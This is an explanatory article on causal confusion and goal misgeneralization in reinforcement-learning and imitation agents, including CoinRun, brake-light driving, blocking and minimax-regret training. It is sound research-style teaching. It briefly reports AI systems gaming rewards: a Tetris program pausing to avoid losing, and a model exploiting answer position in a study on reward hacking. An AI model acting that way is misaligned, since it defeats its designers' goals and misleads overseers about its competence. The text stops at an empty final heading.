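# Causal confusion: how learning agents attribute reward and harm to the wrong objects

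## What causal confusion is, and how an agent comes to value or avoid an object

Causal confusion is a learning failure in which an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, comes to rely on something that accompanied success or harm during training instead of what caused it. The agent does well as long as the two occur together, but when they separate it does the wrong thing, sometimes as skillfully as before. Researchers have found the problem in game-playing programs, driving systems and language models. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, also call it causal misidentification.

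One case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

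The other case is an illustration from de Haan and colleagues. A network learns to drive by copying a human from images that show both the road and the dashboard. It learns to brake only when the dashboard's brake light is already on.

The information was correct in both cases: the coin gave reward, and the human driver braked at the right moments. The problem lies in how the learning procedure used that information.

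### How reward and imitation change a network

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, as a cycle in which the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and then observes the next state and a single number, the reward. The agent's policy maps observations to actions. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. This estimate is useful in CoinRun, where the agent earns nothing until it reaches the coin. Without it, a good jump in the middle of a level would not count as progress.

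A stripped-down coin game shows how a reward changes the value function. Suppose the function has just two features to work with, "coin in view" and "wall in view", each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. After each attempt a standard learning rule adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (reward received − reward predicted) × feature value

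Both weights begin at zero. When the agent reaches the end of its first level, the prediction is 0 and the reward is 10. With a step size of 0.1, the coin's weight and the wall's weight each rise by 1. Over many levels the prediction approaches 10 and the two weights settle at 5 each, so the wall gets half the credit even though the coin alone produced the reward. If the wall is more conspicuous and its feature has a value of 2, perhaps because it fills more of the screen, the same rule ends with the wall accounting for 8 of the predicted 10 and the coin for 2. The rule adjusts a weight whenever its feature is present and the prediction is wrong, whether or not the feature caused the reward.

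Harm works the same way with the sign reversed. If an agent loses 10 points for touching a saw and every saw hangs under a red lamp, the lamp's weight falls along with the saw's. An agent can also learn to avoid something that carries no penalty. Enemies in CoinRun don't take away points, but an agent that is killed never reaches the coin, so being close to an enemy gets a lower estimated value.

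Training changes the policy along with the value function. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which the policy is the "actor" and the value function the "critic". Roughly, when an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, training makes that action more probable in similar situations. Which situations count as similar depends on the features the network uses. Real networks learn their own features from pixels and have far more than two weights, so nobody can read the division of credit from a pair of numbers, but the same difficulty remains. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that standard agents exploit any feature that correlates with reward, whether or not it causes the reward.

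*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is better understood as strengthening whatever computations led to it. Most practitioners instead treat reward as a statement of how good each outcome is. On the essay's view, rewarding a robot for picking up trash builds up routines for recognising and seeking trash. This account of what trained agents end up pursuing is contested, but it fits the coin agent fairly well, because each reward strengthened running to the right.

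Behavioural cloning uses no reward. An expert performs the task while each observation is recorded with the action taken, for example a camera image with the position of the brake pedal. A network then learns to predict the action from the observation, and training adjusts its weights so that it relies on whatever parts of the image make the prediction more accurate. The brake light helps a lot because the pedal switches it on. The network never drives during training. It only predicts what the expert did, and a prediction based on the light counts as much as one based on the pedestrian.

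### The coin, the wall and what an intervention changes

In the coin game, the coin is the causal feature because touching it produces the reward. The wall is a spurious feature, which occurs with the reward in training but doesn't produce it. The coin and the wall occur together because they share a cause, the program that generates the levels, which always puts the coin beside the end wall. The driving case is similar. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that a hazard on the road makes the expert brake, which turns on the light.

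Intervening on the features will show which is which, but watching more training levels will not. Intervening on a feature means setting it by hand, independently of its usual causes, and seeing what else changes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference between observing and intervening with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, because the season affects how long it runs. If the farmer turns it on for ten minutes instead, the season no longer determines the running time, so the farmer learns nothing about the season from it. With *d* as the running time, statisticians write the first case as a probability given *d* and the second as a probability given do(*d*).

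For the coin game, take levels that the agent completes:

- P(reward | wall reached) = 1 in the training levels, where a coin always stands there.
- P(reward | do(wall)) = 0, if an experimenter builds a bare wall halfway along and the agent touches it.
- P(reward | do(coin)) = 1, wherever the experimenter puts the coin, provided the agent touches it.

A spurious feature can still be useful. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and bright nights, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but someone could predict the tide fairly well by measuring the light. Similarly, an agent that runs to the wall will collect every coin until someone changes the levels.

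Bell and Wang also found that machine-learning papers seldom use "spurious" in this causal sense. Researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it or it does social harm. These concerns are reasonable, but they single out different correlations. The causal sense is easier to apply to reward-trained agents than elsewhere, since the experimenter usually wrote the reward and can test a correlation by moving the object.

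The source of the correlation also matters. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by a skewed choice of training data. The coin's place by the wall is the second kind, and a designer could remove it by generating different levels. The brake light follows the pedal in every working car, so recording more ordinary driving would not weaken that correlation.

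A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. Sometimes the world changes, or an experimenter changes it, as when the coin moves. An imitator causes a shift when it takes control, because its own actions now determine what it sees next. Reward-trained agents can also create the misleading correlation themselves. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) discusses "policy confounding": an agent's habits influence both its past and its future observations, so a cue may predict reward only along the paths the agent usually takes and stop predicting it when something pushes the agent off them.

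### Four failures that are easy to run together

Causal confusion depends on which features an agent relies on, so it may not cause any visible failure. For example, an agent that heads for the wall gets a perfect score on levels where the coin is next to the wall.

Goal misgeneralization occurs after conditions shift from those in training. In Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent trained on a reward *R* now collects little of it because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward *R′*. In a capability failure, the agent loses its competence and does nothing coherent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world, and during training a partner that knew the order led the way. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down,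 it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and kept accumulating penalties. Its competence made the result worse, since acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues formalize the distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure by comparing how probable the agent's path is under two hypotheses. The first is that the path came from an agent pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals. The second is that it came from a "device", a policy with no goal, averaged over possible policies. Goal misgeneralization means that the path is more probable under the first hypothesis but the reward is still low. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was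 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so most experiments rely on a less formal judgement of whether the agent still gets around competently. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, they treat the failure as one of capability.

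Causal confusion can leave an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal or unable to do its task. The coin agent still moves skillfully but goes to the wrong place. The cloned driver is harder to describe as pursuing a goal. It waits to brake until it sees a light that only its own braking would turn on, which looks more like an inability to drive.

Goal misgeneralization does not always involve a spurious feature. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent that was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few remained. Chopping did cause the reward, but the agent had no experience of scarcity. It learned to chop indiscriminately and stripped most copies of its world bare before it recovered.

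A badly written reward is a different fault from causal confusion, and it is the designer's mistake. The standard example is a Tetris program that learned to pause the game to avoid losing. Scores distinguish the two faults in practice, because a program that exploits a badly written reward scores well on it, whereas the coin agent scores badly on the reward that trained it. Rewriting the reward might fix the Tetris program but would not help the coin agent, whose reward was correct from the start. The coin agent needed training levels in which the coin was somewhere else.

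### The same problem in image classifiers

Outside the study of agents, causal confusion is usually called shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the category, because it had learned the objects' positions and not their shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a more serious case, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It had largely learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

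Ordinary testing often misses this because the held-out examples contain the same spurious correlations as the training set, so the score stays high (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Likewise, testing an agent on a thousand new CoinRun levels would not have revealed the problem if the coin was still by the wall in every level.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include the Tetris program. That is fair, since the cases are similar, but it blurs the distinction between a bad reward and a good reward that was badly learned. A more important difference for what follows is that an agent's actions affect what it encounters next, while a classifier's answers don't change the next picture it receives. A small error can therefore lead an agent into situations unlike any in its training, and an agent that avoids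 something may never learn that it was harmless.

### What it means to attribute reward to an object

A network that receives pixels may have no representation of a wall, let alone a belief about one, so it is probably wrong to say that the agent "thinks the wall gives the reward". Geirhos and colleagues recommend a version of Morgan's Canon, an old rule in animal psychology against explaining behaviour by higher mental processes when simpler ones will do. They give the example of rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

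An agent attributes reward to an object, in the sense that experiments can test, if the object's features control the agent's behaviour or value estimates when everything else stays fixed. This definition doesn't require the agent to have beliefs. An experimenter can move the coin and see whether the agent's route changes, or remove the saw, leave the lamp, and see whether the agent still makes a detour. Shah and colleagues similarly define goals by whether behaviour is consistent with them, and explicitly do not require the agent to have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

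In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of test to language-model agents that can search the web or run code. They used reward to train an agent on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions, and attached a meaningless tag, made to look like a web-index label, to the factual questions only. Then they gave it school arithmetic problems with and without the tag. The agent searched the web on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the untagged ones. Only the tag differed, so the tag caused the gap, though this doesn't show what, if anything, the model represents about it. Accuracy was similar (83.0% against 84.4%), so a developer who checked only the answers would have seen little wrong.

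Looking inside the network can add to such a test but does not replace it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right region of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network often still heads for the top right corner, even though several of its internal channels track where the cheese is. Different parts of an agent can also depend on different features, as Langosco and colleagues found for the policy and the value function in CoinRun. What an agent appears to value may therefore depend on whether we look at its value estimates or its actions.

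Different kinds of evidence on causal confusion can establish different things. Mathematical arguments can show what a set of training experiences leaves undetermined, but not how a particular network will resolve it. In imitation experiments, researchers add or hide a suspect feature and compare the resulting behaviour, so they can detect cases where extra information does harm. Moving or swapping the rewarded object is the most direct test of what a policy heads for, but researchers have mostly done this in small games and under shifts they chose themselves. Experiments with altered Atari games test agents that already play well, and agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels. Researchers also study reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score behaviour, to see whether the reward itself contains the same confusion. Hazard tests measure whether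 avoidance follows the danger when it moves or changes appearance, and they must account for the fact that an agent that stays away learns nothing new. Trials of training methods come closest to testing the explanation, because if breaking a correlation in training changes what the agent does later, the correlation was at least part of the cause.

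## Why reward alone cannot tell a cause from what accompanies it

In the simplified coin game, the value function has one weight for the coin, *c*, and one for the wall, *w*. Training brings their sum to 10 but does not determine either weight, because every level in which the coin and wall appear together gives the same equation, *c* + *w* = 10. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and adding more such levels does not rule any of them out. The table shows what four of these pairs predict, including for two cases that never occur in training.

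| Coin's weight, wall's weight | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 0, 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Actual reward | 10 | 10 | 0 |

All four pairs fit the training levels perfectly, so a longer training run cannot favour the correct one. A bigger reward doesn't help either, since a reward of 100 would make every weight ten times larger. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended cue for their network, which sorted stars from moons by position. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) recreates the problem in a language model, using a biased training set in which the correct option was always A. Rewarding correct answers therefore also rewarded choosing A, and the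 model learned to choose by position.

### How gradient descent picks one answer

Training still ends at one pair of weights. The rule that adjusts them is a simple form of gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. When both features have the value 1, it changes both weights by the same amount, so both rise from 0 to 5. With a step size of 0.1, the error shrinks by a fifth at every level. The split is even only because the weights started equal, since the rule never changes the difference between them. If the coin's weight had started at 0 and the wall's at 6, each would have gained 2, ending at 2 and 8.

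A stronger signal also gets a larger share of the prediction, which is why a wall with a feature value of 2 took 8 of the predicted 10. The wall's weight changes twice as fast as the coin's, and each unit of weight counts double in the prediction, so the wall's contribution grows four times as fast. If the wall's signal were three times as strong as the coin's, the split would be 9 to 1. A policy that followed these estimates would run to a wall with no coin beside it rather than to a coin in the middle of the level.

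### Adding a few levels that separate the coin from the wall

Suppose the designer changes the level generator so that in a small share *p* of attempts the agent meets the coin and the wall separately. In half of these attempts it reaches a coin with no wall in view and receives 10, and in the other half it reaches a wall with no coin and receives nothing. This adds two equations, *c* = 10 and *w* = 0, so only one pair of weights satisfies all three equations, however small *p* is.

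Learning it can take a long time, though. Start from weights of 5 and 5. A bare wall yields a prediction of 5 and a reward of 0, so the wall's weight drops by 0.5. The ordinary levels that follow then find the sum too low and raise both weights by 0.25 to restore it. The net result is that 0.25 of credit has moved from the wall to the coin, and nothing more moves until the next separated attempt. On average, after *n* attempts:

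*w* = 5 × (1 − step size × *p*/2)ⁿ

With a step size of 0.1, the wall's weight takes about 690 attempts to halve when *p* is 2%, and about 13,900 when *p* is 0.1%. The original error halved in about three attempts. The correction speed is proportional to *p* because only separated attempts give information about which feature matters.

A developer would also see little warning in the training curve. At weights of 5 and 5, the average squared error is 25*p*. For *p* = 0.1% that is 0.025, compared with 100 when training began. The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the agent's behavior doesn't affect how often separated attempts occur. An agent that already runs for the wall will run past many of the coins that could have corrected its weights.

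### The same rule in animal learning

Psychologists know this update as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, after the two researchers who published it in 1972 to explain how animals learn that one event predicts another. *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* writes it as:

Δ*V*ᵢ = αβ(λ − Σ*V*ⱼ*x*ⱼ)*x*ᵢ

Here *V*ᵢ is the strength of the association between cue *i* and the outcome, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. λ is the maximum associative strength the outcome can support, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. (This α is unrelated to the training share α below.) If we read *V* as a weight, αβ as the step size and λ as the reward of 10, this is the same rule that split the credit between coin and wall. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) traces it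 to the "delta rule" of the engineers Widrow and Hoff, which preceded it by about a decade. The generalised form of the delta rule, backpropagation, is used to train modern neural networks.

*From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that Rescorla and Wagner calculated one prediction error from the summed predictions of all the cues present, whereas earlier theory calculated a separate error for each cue. If the coin and the wall had separate errors, their predictions would each rise to 10 independently. Because they share one error, the more of the reward one cue predicts, the less is left for the other to predict.

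The rule explains an effect called blocking. The psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a light came before a shock, then presented the light together with a noise before the same shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the noise. Under the rule, the light already predicted the whole outcome, so the error was zero and the noise gained nothing. If the first phase had stopped with the light at 9 out of 10, the noise would have gained 0.5.

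Blocking can hide a real cause. An agent might first learn in levels where touching the end wall earns the reward. The designer might then put a coin beside each wall and make the coin the only source of reward. The critic's predictions would remain correct, so the coin would gain no weight.

The order of training matters too. Hoppe and colleagues simulated Kamin's procedure in reverse, presenting the light and tone together first and then the light alone. Both cues reach about 5, then the light climbs to about 10, while the tone stays at about 5 because the rule never changes the weight of an absent cue. Presenting the two together again would give a prediction of about 15. A reward of 10 would then lower both weights, because reward strengthens a cue only when it exceeds what the cues present predicted. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes a similar drop in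 animals after Rescorla trained two cues separately and then rewarded them together, which weakened the response to each one.

Signal strength also matters in animals. In overshadowing, a more noticeable cue gets most of the credit when it appears with a fainter one. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* notes that the Rescorla–Wagner model explains this with a separate salience term for each cue. In the coin game, doubling the wall's signal has the same effect as giving it four times the coin's salience. Hoppe and colleagues object that explaining learning by salience can become circular, because researchers may have no evidence that a cue is salient apart from the learning itself. This is a fair worry about animals, but in an artificial network an experimenter can set a signal's strength in advance.

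There is some evidence that the same pattern occurs in networks that learn from pixels, though they are far more complex than the two-weight model. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used reward to train 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes, most of them on one goal and then another. They then put pairs of objects in the mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. One agent learned to reach a red object and then a red cross. It valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did, while its preference for red grew stronger. The same pattern held on average across all agents whose two goals shared a feature. We would expect this from blocking, since redness already accounted for most of the reward when the cross appeared.

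### What a causal model adds

The weights describe what a learner does with its data. A causal model describes what produced the data. de Haan and colleagues use a functional causal model, which consists of a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and an equation that calculates each variable from its direct causes and random noise. The coin game needs no noise. For any spot the agent touches:

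- coin present = 1 at the end of the level, 0 elsewhere
- wall present = 1 at the end of the level, 0 elsewhere
- reward = 10 × coin present

Intervening on the wall means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows that point into the wall. The wall does not appear in the equation for reward, so building or demolishing a wall does not change the reward.

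A second model could end with "reward = 10 × wall present", and a third with "reward = 5 × coin present + 5 × wall present". All three produce identical training data and differ only in what they predict under interventions. With *n* candidate features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is more than a million for 20 features.

De Haan and colleagues note that, in general, nobody can infer causes from observation alone. Statistical methods that try to do so need further assumptions. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) relies on one called faithfulness, which is roughly the assumption that when two variables look unrelated in the data, the causal graph is the reason and not a coincidence. The coin game violates this assumption because anyone who already knows about either the wall or the coin learns nothing more about the reward from the other.

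Someone who knows the causes can predict the outcome under a wide range of shifts. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first formalising the idea that a model predicting a target from its direct causes remains correct under interventions on any other variable. This holds because those interventions replace other equations and leave the target's own equation unchanged. In the table above, only the weights 10 and 0 match the actual reward in every column.

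*Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) gives a slightly larger example, with a target *y*, its direct causes *x*₂ and *x*₃, and two other variables, *x*₁ and *x*₄. Interventions on *x*₂ change how *x*₁ relates to *y*, and interventions on *x*₃ and *x*₄ change how *x*₄ relates to *y*. None of these interventions, even those on the causes themselves, changes how *x*₂ and *x*₃ together relate to *y*.

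An imitator learns to match the expert's action. De Haan and colleagues treat any shift in what the imitator observes as an intervention on the observation, so the imitator needs to know what the expert would do if someone set each feature by hand. For example, switching the brake light on by hand would not change how much the human driver brakes. They prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting the expert's response to such interventions correctly requires the correct causal graph.

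Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write the resulting condition for a robot's policy as P(*a* | *u*, *v*) = P(*a* | *u*), where *a* is the action, *u* might be the shape and position of an object to pick up, and *v* might be the texture of the background. The policy should act the same way whatever the background. If each object always had the same background in training, the only way to check this is to show the policy an object against a different background.

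The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same.** If the designer moves the reward from coins to gems, a policy that has correctly learned about coins will fail.
- **The learner observes all the direct causes.** *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) shows how a hidden cause can undermine the result. Suppose a coin pays only when a hidden switch is on. If the switch is on less often after training, the relation between coins and reward changes too.
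- **The learner can represent the features separately.** If a network has a single internal feature that mixes coin and wall, it cannot use one without the other.
- **The agent can still act.** Knowing that coins matter is no use to an agent that cannot recognise one in new lighting or get to it.

Relying only on causes isn't always the best choice. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* reports that, for a linear causal relation, the causal predictor has better worst-case performance than any other when interventions can change every variable except the target by any amount. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) finds that a fully invariant predictor is optimal only against arbitrarily strong interventions, and aims instead for the best worst-case performance under shifts of limited size. If a crate sometimes hides the coin, an agent that ignores walls has no cue to follow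 in those levels. An agent that heads for the wall when it can't see the coin will do better, as long as most levels still have the coin by the wall. This hardly matters for a coin, but the choice is harder when the cue is a warning sign and the hidden object is dangerous.

### How rare distinguishing levels can be

In the linear example, including any separated levels makes the correct answer unique, but training may stop long before finding it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a more general version of this for policies. It compares an intended goal, such as reaching the coin, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level, and scales the return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less) to lie between 0 and 1.

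A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, with margin *C*, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Training finds only a policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best.

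If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly after the shift and falls more than β × *C* short of the best intended return. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. This policy loses no intended return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. After the shift, it loses more than *C* in a share β of levels.

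For example, suppose that 1% of training levels have the coin on a side platform, where an agent that always runs to the end misses it. Reaching the coin is worth 1, ignoring any reduction for delay, and the tolerance is 2%. The agent scores 0.99 in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of later levels have the coin on a side platform, its score falls to 0.10. With *C* set at 0.9, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of more than 0.81, and the actual shortfall is 0.90.

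Training isn't necessarily safe when α is above ε. If the proxy policy loses only 0.3 in each distinguishing level, it stays within a 2% tolerance until those levels make up nearly 7% of training. A designer also can't set ε directly, because it depends on the network, the algorithm and how long training runs. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two small grid worlds but about 1% in another, and training based on regret usually needed fewer.

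Regret is the difference between a policy's return in a level and the highest return any policy could get there. Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax expected regret instead selects the policy with the lowest expected regret when an adversary, who sees the policy, picks the mix of levels that makes its regret highest. Poor performance on rare levels then matters even if it barely affects the average, because the adversary can choose a mix containing only those levels.

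Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels. In their main setting, the policy observes which level it is in, so an ideal policy could play every level perfectly and have zero regret. A policy within ε of that ideal therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mix the adversary can choose. In the example, the agent that always runs to the end has a regret of 1 on side-platform levels, above the tolerance of 0.02. A policy that meets the tolerance scores at least 0.98 after the shift, whatever the share of distinguishing levels in training.

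It matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than minimising the agent's return. An adversary that minimises return could choose unsolvable levels, where every policy scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer the coin to the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against such an adversary permits goal misgeneralization. They also prove a converse to the regret result, that any policy robust to every possible shift must be a minimax-regret policy.

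The guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can choose from. If none of them separates the coin from the wall, the agent still can't determine from reward which of the two it is being rewarded for reaching. The reward must also be correct in rare levels, which designers may never have examined closely. When the policy can't observe everything about the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound loosens by that amount.

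The result about ordinary training shows that a policy with the wrong goal can pass, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Policies with the right goal pass too, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well.

### Why one feature wins

Researchers have suggested several sources of this bias, of which signal strength has the best support. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They made artificial data with a core feature that gave the right answer 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was no more reliable but had a stronger signal. When the two were equally reliable,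 networks relied more on the shortcut. When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, they relied more on it even if it was less reliable, and this effect was greater in deeper networks.

Purely linear models showed little of this bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. Each feature had some independent noise, so there was a single best linear weighting, and a linear model could find it whatever the scale of the inputs. The coin example is different because the coin and the wall are perfectly redundant in training. Many weightings fit equally well, so something other than fit determines which one even a linear model learns.

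A formula for this trade-off has been derived for networks with a layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. The network relies more on the feature with the larger product of signal strength and a measure of reliability. By this formula, a feature that is right 85% of the time would need a signal only about 1.24 times as strong to outweigh one that is right 90% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes a very wide two-layer network, features with little variation and an approximation to the ReLU function. Size had the predicted effect in images, where a standard classifier relied more on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label more reliably. An end wall that fills one side of the screen would have the same advantage over a small coin, although these experiments tested classification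 and not learning from reward.

How often a feature accompanies reward also affects how much credit it gets. In Hoppe and colleagues' simulation, the light sometimes came alone and sometimes with the tone, in random order, and food always followed. Eventually all the credit went to the light. Something similar could happen to a critic that estimates reward several steps ahead. Suppose the tall wall is visible in every view that leads to reward, but a crate hides the coin in half of them. To predict the reward when only the wall is visible, the critic must give the wall a weight of 10. The wall then accounts for the full reward when both are visible, so the coin gets a weight of zero even though it causes the reward. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a related result for image classifiers, which learned a shortcut more easily when it correlated more strongly with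 the correct label.

The argument from simplicity is more speculative. The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that "go to the end of the level" is a simpler goal than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". A simpler goal should constrain fewer of a network's parameters, so more networks would pursue it and training would be more likely to find one. The post compares this to a search in three-dimensional space, which is more likely to hit a surface than a line.

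The rule "go to the coin" also fits the training levels and sounds no more complicated than "go to the end". The relevant difference is how much a particular network needs in order to detect a coin or a wall, which depends on signal strength. In the linear example, suppose the wall's signal is twice as strong and the designer penalises the total size of the weights, a standard way to favour solutions that use few features. Using only the wall takes a weight of 5 and using only the coin takes a weight of 10, so the penalty favours the wall. A commenter on the post argued that the order in which a network learns things probably matters more than how many solutions there are. The post proposes some experiments but doesn't report any.

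Which feature a network learns to rely on can depend on its random starting weights. In the linear example, training preserves any initial difference between the two weights. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen, who found that when two image features were equally predictive, networks usually learned to represent the one that was easier to read out of the network before training. Two agents with the same training could therefore end up with different goals because they started with different weights.

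Brown and Young combined several of these influences in a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model extends the linear account from value estimates to policies. It treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values, and training raises the value of the current goal to a target level. If a goal's two features have equally strong signals and the agent starts with no preferences, each feature gets half of the value, as the coin and the wall did. Features with stronger signals gain more, and values from earlier training carry over.

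The model used 57 fitted numbers, shared across 298 agents, and correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in 87.7% of the clear-cut cases. A version that considered only the most recent goal was right in 77.3%, so an agent's earlier training matters. A version that used all the training but ignored its order was right in 87.1%, which suggests that order effects like the one with the red cross make only a small difference. These results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent from only one random start, so they could not measure how often chance alone would have changed its preference.

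## Experiments on imitating an expert

In CoinRun, the misleading correlation came from the design of the levels. An imitator's training data can contain a misleading correlation that nobody designed, because an expert's actions affect what the expert sees next. For example, a driver who has just braked sees the car slow down and the brake light come on, and usually keeps braking, so both observations are correlated with braking.

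According to de Haan and colleagues, the previous situation and the previous action together influence everything in the present observation, including the pedestrian's distance, which makes the driver brake, and the light, which doesn't. The two therefore stay correlated throughout the demonstrations. The correlation breaks down once the imitator drives, because its own actions, rather than the expert's, then influence what it observes.

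### More information, better prediction, worse control

To test this, de Haan and colleagues took five standard control tasks and gave the imitator the expert's previous action as extra information. The tasks were MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the list of numbers the imitator received, without marking its position. In the Atari games, they showed it as a small digit on the screen. A comparison group of imitators received random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the ordinary screen in the Atari games. Both groups used the same network design and the same demonstrations, which came from programs that de Haan and colleagues had trained with reward.

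The extra input made the imitators perform worse, although an ideal learner could have ignored it. Both groups predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they had to act for themselves, the comparison group approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison group but played worse.

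De Haan and colleagues treat this combination, where more information leads to worse performance, as the telltale sign of causal confusion. Causal confusion differs from overfitting, the usual explanation for a network's poor performance, because a network that had merely memorised its training examples would also do badly on held-out demonstrations. A developer who compares policies by their prediction error, the obvious method when trial runs are expensive, may therefore pick the worse one.

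The cue in these experiments was planted deliberately. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, which used the near-photorealistic game Grand Theft Auto V. The imitators learned from overhead images, with or without a record of the car's recent positions. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the expert's actions, and an "intervention" here means taking over the driving from the policy.

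| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Adding the history improved prediction but cut the distance driven by almost half. Interventions and collisions roughly doubled, although the spread in both is wide. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that the problem occurs in realistic settings. The result is less clear-cut than the one with the planted digit, because a record of positions contains more than the previous action, and the original study did not attribute the result to causal confusion. But the pattern is the same, and de Haan and colleagues cite two other driving projects in which adding history made imitators worse.

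### Finding the causes by trial

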